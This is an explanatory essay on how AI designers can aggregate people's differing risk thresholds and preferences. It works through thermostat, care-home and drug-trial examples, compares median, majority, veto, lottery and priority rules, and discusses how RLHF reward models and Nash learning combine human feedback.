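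The main reason to ask the public is that a catastrophe would harm people who never bought the product or shared in the profits. Developers have a commercial reason to tolerate more risk than these people would, and academic experts may value progress in their field more than others do. People may also trust a limit more if the public helped to set it, but this argument is weaker because people can trust a badly chosen limit.

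When people's answers change with how a question is framed, researchers have a reason to ask more carefully, but not necessarily to hand the decision to experts. Groups like those that draw up minimum household budgets in Britain could consider a catastrophic risk as a percentage, as a number of expected deaths and in comparison with the risk of flying, and explain any differences between their answers. They could then decide how much risk a given benefit is worth, and experts could work out what evidence would show that a system stays within that limit.

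The experts might report that no developer can yet demonstrate this. Developers would then have good reason to ask for a looser limit, but the Australians' answers about delay suggest the public might prefer to wait.

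## Combining the thresholds of people who disagree

People can disagree so much about a threshold that no single number describes them. In *Patient preferences on rheumatoid arthritis second-line treatment*, Schölin Bywall, Kihlbom and colleagues (2020) analysed 15 choices between two hypothetical drugs by each of 358 Swedish patients. The drugs differed in features such as how many patients in 100 would improve enough, and how likely they were to cause psychological side effects such as anxiety, depression or poor sleep. The researchers sorted the patients into three groups by their preferences. For each group, they calculated how much more effective a drug would have to be to make up for a rise in the chance of psychological side effects from 0.1% to 10%.

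| What mattered most to the group | Share of patients | Extra effectiveness required |
|---|---|---|
| How well the drug works | 34% | 9.3 points |
| How they take the drug | 28% | 75.0 points |
| Severe side effects | 38% | 65.3 points |

The average, weighted by group size, is 49 points. A hospital that used this average as its threshold would withhold drugs that a third of the patients would take and offer drugs that the others would refuse.

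The larger figures need some caution. The drugs in the survey helped between 30 and 70 patients in 100, so no choice offered a gain of more than 40 points. The figure of 75 also seems to come from dividing by a weight that the researchers had rounded to 0.01. With the unrounded weight, it could be anywhere from 50 to 150. The survey does show that about a third of patients would accept the side effects for a small gain, and that no gain on offer would have been enough for the rest.

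Each group was also stricter about some harms than others. For the same rise in severe side effects, patients who cared most about severe side effects wanted 91 extra points, while those who cared most about how they took the drug wanted only 21. A designer therefore can't classify people as cautious or bold once and use that classification for every limit.

A doctor can ask each patient, but an AI system often has to make one decision for everybody.

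### Five people and one thermostat

Suppose an AI system controls the temperature of a shared office. Ana would accept 18–20 degrees, Ben 19–22, Chloe 20–23, Dan 21–24 and Eva 22–25. No temperature suits them all, because Eva's minimum is above Ana's maximum. The table shows what the system would be allowed to do under seven rules.

| Rule | Acceptable temperatures | Fewest people satisfied at any of them |
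|---|---|---|
| Only what everyone accepts | None | – |
| Anything that someone accepts | 18–25 | 1 |
| Average minimum to average maximum | 20–22.8 | 2 |
| Median minimum to median maximum | 20–23 | 2 |
| Whatever a majority accepts | Exactly 20, and 21–23 | 3 |
| Whatever the most people accept | Exactly 22 | 4 |
| Whatever keeps the worst miss smallest | Exactly 21 | 3 |

The median is the middle number when all the answers are in order. The medians here give the same range as Chloe's. The system could meet its goal by keeping the office at 20.5 degrees all winter, even though only Ben and Chloe are comfortable at that temperature.

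Allowing only what a majority accepts rules out 20.5, but it leaves a gap between 20 and 21. Dima and colleagues' planner can't use a set with a gap in it, so the designer would have to drop the isolated 20 and allow 21–23.

In *The Limits of Tolerance* (2025), the law professor Alan Miller defends using the median range with its gaps filled in. He gives the example of a jury deciding whether a false statement about someone's politics harms their reputation. The jurors may all say that it does, some because it makes the person look too left-wing and others because it makes them look too right-wing. If the court counted all objections together, it might find every statement harmful, so Miller counts the two kinds separately. In the office, three of the five people object to 20.5 degrees, but two are too cold and one is too warm, so no majority wants a change in either direction. This is a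 good argument for a court, which needs a coherent standard, but a weaker one for an office, where three of the five people would be uncomfortable.

Miller's general rule takes the *p*-th lowest minimum and the *q*-th highest maximum. With *n* people, *p* + *q* must be at most *n* + 1, which guarantees that the minimum is below the maximum. In the office, setting *p* and *q* both to 1 gives 18–25, setting both to 2 gives 19–24, and setting both to 3 gives the medians. *p* and *q* can also differ. If cold did more harm than heat, the designer could choose *p* = 4 and *q* = 2, which gives 21–24.

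### When ranges overlap

A designer can check whether any temperature suits everyone by comparing the highest minimum with the lowest maximum. At least one does if the highest minimum is no higher than the lowest maximum, which is always true when every two people's ranges overlap. That pairwise overlap guarantees a shared value is the simplest case of a theorem Eduard Helly proved in 1913.

Berg, Norine and colleagues (2008), in *Voting in agreeable societies*, extended the idea to groups that agree less. If at least *k* people out of every *m* share an acceptable value, then some value suits at least

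(*k* − 1) / (*m* − 1)

of the whole group. In the office, any four people include three who share a temperature, so *k* = 3 and *m* = 4, and some temperature must suit at least two-thirds of the five. That means at least four people, and 22 degrees does suit four.

The proof is easiest to follow when any three people include at least two whose ranges overlap. Ana's and Eva's ranges don't overlap, so everyone else's range must overlap with at least one of theirs. Nobody has a lower maximum than Ana's 20 or a higher minimum than Eva's 22, so every range must include 20 or 22. One of those temperatures therefore suits at least half the group.

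Berg and colleagues also describe a street with 14 restaurants where each resident eats only at the nearest five. Any three residents list 15 places in total, so at least two of them must share a restaurant. The theorem then implies that at least half the residents share some restaurant. A designer who already has everybody's range can count how many people accept each outcome, so the theorem is mainly useful for explaining how moderate tolerance in each person can add up to wide agreement in the group.

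If every two people's acceptable ranges overlap, some value suits everyone, provided that no one's range has gaps. But ranges can have gaps. For example, someone might be free for a meeting early in the morning or late in the afternoon, but not in between. *Double-Interval Societies* (Klawe, Nyman and colleagues, 2013) studies groups in which each person accepts two separate ranges and every two people overlap. In one family of such groups, the most widely accepted value suits only about 35% to 39% of people when the group is large.

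### Medians and honest answers

People who know how a designer will combine their answers may exaggerate. If Eva claims to need 32–35 degrees, the averages rise to 22–24.8, which is almost exactly her real range. The medians stay at 20–23.

*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) shows that if a group adopts the median of its members' stated ideal values, nobody can get a better result by lying. This holds when each person likes other values less the further they are from their ideal on either side. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) applies this result to people who rate a chatbot's responses. If three people think a response deserves 3, 6 and 6 out of 10, the average is 5. The first person can lower the average to 4 by rating the response 0, but the median stays at 6.

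Yu (2026), in *Strategy-proof interval aggregation*, proved that when an odd number of people each give a range, taking the medians of the bounds is the only rule that meets three conditions. It treats everyone alike, gives no individual a reason to lie, and never picks a range when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. With an even number of people, no rule meets all three, so a designer who can choose the size of a panel should choose an odd number.

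People can manipulate medians by coordinating their answers. Suppose three other colleagues, Faye, Gus and Hana, want office temperature ranges of 18–24, 20–26 and 22–23 degrees respectively. The median minimum and maximum give a range of 20–24. Faye cares mostly about the minimum and Gus mostly about the maximum. If Gus claims a minimum of 19 and Faye claims a maximum of 25, the range becomes 19–25. Faye and Gus both prefer this range, but it is worse for Hana at both ends. Yu shows that a rule can prevent every such deal only if it fixes one end of the range in advance or responds to just one person.

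A more basic difficulty is that these results assume people want the group's range to match their own, but someone can tolerate far more than they would like. Suppose Chloe tolerates 18–25 degrees but prefers 24. If she reports the range she tolerates, the medians give 19–24. If she claims to need 24–25, they give 21–24, which suits her better. The designer could instead ask which range she would choose for the office, but her answer would not show what she would accept. In a survey of thousands, one person's answer hardly changes the result, so lying is mainly a problem in small panels or when groups coordinate their answers.

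### Ten hours for three tasks

Medians can also fail when everyone is honest. Suppose a robot in a care home has ten hours a day to divide between cleaning, cooking and keeping residents company. Three residents state the minimum they would accept.

| | Cleaning | Cooking | Company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Joe | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Lena | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Median | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
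| Average | 3⅓ | 3⅓ | 3⅓ | 10 |

Each resident's request fits within the ten available hours, but the medians add up to 15. The averages fit, but they leave every resident short on both of the tasks they care about. Any other formula that treats the residents alike and the tasks alike, uses all ten hours and involves no randomness must also give each task 3⅓ hours, because nothing in the requests distinguishes one task from another.

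Philosophers call this pattern the discursive dilemma. A majority of the residents thinks that the robot should clean for at least five hours, and majorities think the same about cooking and company. Yet all three residents would deny that it should do all of these in one day. The majority's judgements are therefore inconsistent, even though each resident's are consistent. Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed such cases formally in 2002, and Conitzer and colleagues cite their work as a warning against combining judgements naively.

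The designer could have people judge whole plans instead of separate numbers. In this case, that only shows the extent of the disagreement, since each feasible plan satisfies at most one resident. The designer needs to know how the residents would trade one task against another, as with a single person who has several thresholds. If they would all accept three hours wherever they asked for five, a plan with three hours of each task would satisfy everyone and leave an hour to spare.

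Extra dimensions weaken the overlap theorems too. In the office, among any four people, three could accept the same temperature. With two dimensions and limits that trade off against each other, the same degree of overlap guarantees an outcome that suits only about 9% of the group, though Berg and colleagues think the formula probably underestimates this share. If everyone sets separate floors and ceilings, that overlap guarantees an outcome that suits all but one person, but only when every combination is available. Ida, Joe and Lena would all accept five hours of everything, but that would take 15 hours, which the robot doesn't have.

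### Vetoes and majorities

The simplest way to respect everyone's thresholds is to allow only what all of them accept, as in Simon's 1955 rule. Nobody then has to live with an outcome they consider unacceptable. But one person can block everything, and in a large group somebody probably will. About 6% of people in the depression survey refused psychotherapy even if it always worked. If refusals are that common, a random group of 20 has a 71% chance of including at least one. A veto also tends to preserve the present situation, which may be worse for some people than the change. The arthritis patients who wanted a more effective drug would stay in pain because others objected to its side effects.

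Supporters of vetoes can reply that they need vetoes only for grave harms, where most people's limits are strict anyway. That is reasonable, but people would then have to argue about which harms are grave enough to justify a veto.

A median or majority rule stops one extreme answer from setting the threshold, but it can ignore a large minority. The median arthritis patient wanted 65 extra points of effectiveness. A hospital that used this figure would deny the drug to the third of patients who would have taken it for nine extra points. A common defense of majority rule, that everyone wins some decisions and loses others, works only if the losers change, and in the office Ana loses every day.

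A rule that satisfies as many people as possible would set the office to 22 degrees, which suits everyone but Ana. That is hard to object to if she can tolerate the temperature. But the rule ignores how far a setting exceeds someone's limit, and 22 degrees is two degrees above hers.

The calculation is easy for a thermostat, because one of the stated bounds is always among the best temperatures. It becomes much harder with many people and many dimensions. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) connects it to a problem that is NP-hard and difficult even to approximate. A designer may therefore have to use a solution that leaves out more people than necessary.

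### Those with the most to lose

A designer could instead give priority to whoever would be worst off. At 21 degrees, Ana is one degree too warm and Eva is one degree too cold. Nobody misses their range by as much as Ana does at 22, but two people are uncomfortable instead of one.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same choice with two responses from a language model. The first is worth 2 to everybody, and the second is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The responses tie if the designer adds the values, but the first wins if the designer multiplies them, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

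To apply such a rule, the designer needs to know how strongly people feel, which can't be learned from one comparison per person. Responses can split evenly because people barely care which response they get, or because they form two camps that each hate the other's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell these cases apart under fairly mild assumptions. For thresholds, the designer could ask each person how bad it would be to miss their limit by a given amount.

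One objection is that people would learn to exaggerate their discomfort, and nobody can directly compare Ana's discomfort with Eva's. Priority is easier to defend when it rests on something that others can check. For example, if Eva has a circulation disorder that makes cold dangerous, or if a delivery robot's route passes a school, the designer has a reason to give some people's limits more weight.

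### Chance and taking turns

When no single outcome satisfies everyone, a lottery over outcomes may come closer. Suppose Ida and Joe each need an average value of at least 4. One plan is worth 10 to Ida and nothing to Joe, and another is worth 10 to Joe and nothing to Ida. Neither plan is acceptable to both, but choosing between them by coin toss gives each person an average of 5. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* uses this effect to look for lotteries that everyone accepts, but it sets aside the possibility that people lie about their thresholds.

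Jobst Heitzig, one of the designers of the planner that works with aspiration sets, has also worked on voting methods that involve chance, including in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020). These methods aim to give each group influence in proportion to its size, so that 51% of people can't win every time, while still giving people a reason to agree on a compromise. In a simple version, everyone names a favourite plan and a compromise. If they all name the same compromise, it wins. Otherwise, the group picks one person's favourite at random.

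In the care home, the natural compromise is 3⅓ hours of each task. The alternative is a daily draw that gives Joe a one-in-three chance of getting the plan he asked for. If five hours is really his minimum, the compromise never gives him an acceptable day, while the draw gives him one about every three days. Taking turns would give him one every third day without relying on chance. The draw and the compromise both give every task 3⅓ hours on average, so a planner whose limits apply only to averages would treat them as equivalent, even though they are different for Joe.

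Lotteries make sense for small decisions that recur. In a single irreversible decision, whoever loses the draw gets no later turn, and the average outcome is a poor guide to what will happen to them. A random draw would also sometimes let the most reckless person in the group decide. Methods like Heitzig's are safer if the designer first excludes plans that would do serious harm, although someone has to decide which plans those are.

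### Separate thresholds

Often the best answer is to keep the thresholds separate. Every range in the office includes either 20 or 22 degrees, so two rooms at those temperatures would suit all five people. Arthritis patients can take different drugs, and owners of household robots can set different spending limits.

Conitzer and colleagues discuss building separate AI systems for groups that disagree. They caution that this may divide people unnecessarily, that systems with different goals may conflict, and that some decisions can't be split, such as which system a national government uses for all its citizens. Halpern and colleagues add that a system fitted closely to one user may narrow the information that user sees and reinforce what they already believe.

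Letting each person have a separate threshold works when the consequences stay with the person who set it. A pedestrian's own safety setting doesn't protect them from a robot on the pavement that follows its owner's setting. When other people are affected, a designer could set one limit for harm to others and let each user choose a limit for everything else, including a stricter limit on harm to themselves.

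### What AI training does with disagreement

Developers of language models already combine the judgements of people who disagree, usually without choosing a rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two responses, and a reward model learns from their choices to score new responses. Halpern and colleagues explain that in the ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each response, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda score. This is named after an 18th-century voting rule. For a response *y*, it is

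Borda(*y*) = the average, over rival responses *y′*, of the share of people who prefer *y* to *y′*.

Borda scores favour responses that most people find reasonably good over ones that some love and others hate. But the comparisons behind these scores, like the Amsterdam experts' rankings of traffic settings, contain no thresholds. A designer who wants the model to stay within limits also has to ask which responses people find acceptable.

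Real reward models can also fail to reflect a judgement that everyone shares. A reward model uses one set of parameters to score all responses, so fitting some comparisons well can make it fit others badly. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model can give a lower score to a response that everyone prefers. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens, but it is a reason to enforce an agreed limit separately rather than rely on training to preserve it.

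The choice of voting rule matters even with perfect data. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known rules produce three different winners. They also show that near-duplicate options can change the result. Suppose 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48% an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters may split evenly between them, leaving the Indian restaurant with the most first choices. Language models produce many near-identical responses, and Halpern and colleagues report that standard reward models are sensitive to them. Asking people which options they find acceptable largely avoids this problem, because a diner who accepts one floor will presumably accept the other.

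One alternative is Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model so that people would not, on average, prefer any rival model's responses. When majority preferences form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, it can mix the three responses instead of picking one arbitrarily. Halpern and colleagues compare this method with standard training by how far average satisfaction can fall below the best achievable level. For large η, where η measures how sharply people's choices reflect what they value, the best achievable level can be at least about η times what standard training achieves. For Nash learning the worst-case ratio is about η/2, and no method that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee a better one. These are theoretical worst cases for average satisfaction, so they don't show that either method meets anyone's minimum.

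Conitzer and colleagues propose having several people judge the same responses and combining their judgements by an explicit rule before training begins. This would let outsiders see which rule the developer chose, though it wouldn't settle which rule is right. The same people could also mark the responses they find unacceptable.

### Whose limits count

Conitzer and colleagues start from the principle that everyone an AI system affects should ideally have a say. But developers have often recruited evaluators through online work platforms, whose workers may differ a lot from the people affected. A designer could instead draw a representative sample of those people, or let them elect representatives. Small children and animals would need someone to represent them.

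Equal votes are the usual starting point, but both Miller and Conitzer et al. see possible exceptions, such as giving more weight to people with more experience. Weighting by experience makes more sense for estimating how often a drug causes depression than for deciding how much depression is acceptable.

Some researchers argue that certain limits should not depend on a vote. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) calls for a non-negotiable floor that comes before any attempt to represent people's preferences, and accepts that this would exclude many preferences people hold. Such a floor protects minorities from a majority that would tolerate harm to them, which medians and head counts cannot guarantee. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) warns of a separate problem with majorities, that training a model on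 average preferences smooths over legitimate differences between groups.

The people who write the floor may mistake their own values for everyone's. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report what a safety limit forbids, who defined it, and whether it suppresses some groups more than others. Reporting this would help the people affected by a bad floor to challenge it, though it wouldn't fix the floor by itself. A floor that rules out only a few severe harms is easier to justify than one that rules out more, because more people are likely to accept it and it leaves more for them to decide.

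Someone also has to choose the rule for everything above the floor, and people who can predict each rule's result will tend to favour the one that suits them. Eva would vote for satisfying as many people as possible, which sets the office to 22 degrees. Ana would vote for keeping the largest miss small, which sets it to 21. If the designer has them agree on a rule before anyone mentions a temperature, they will find it harder to argue for their own comfort in the name of fairness.
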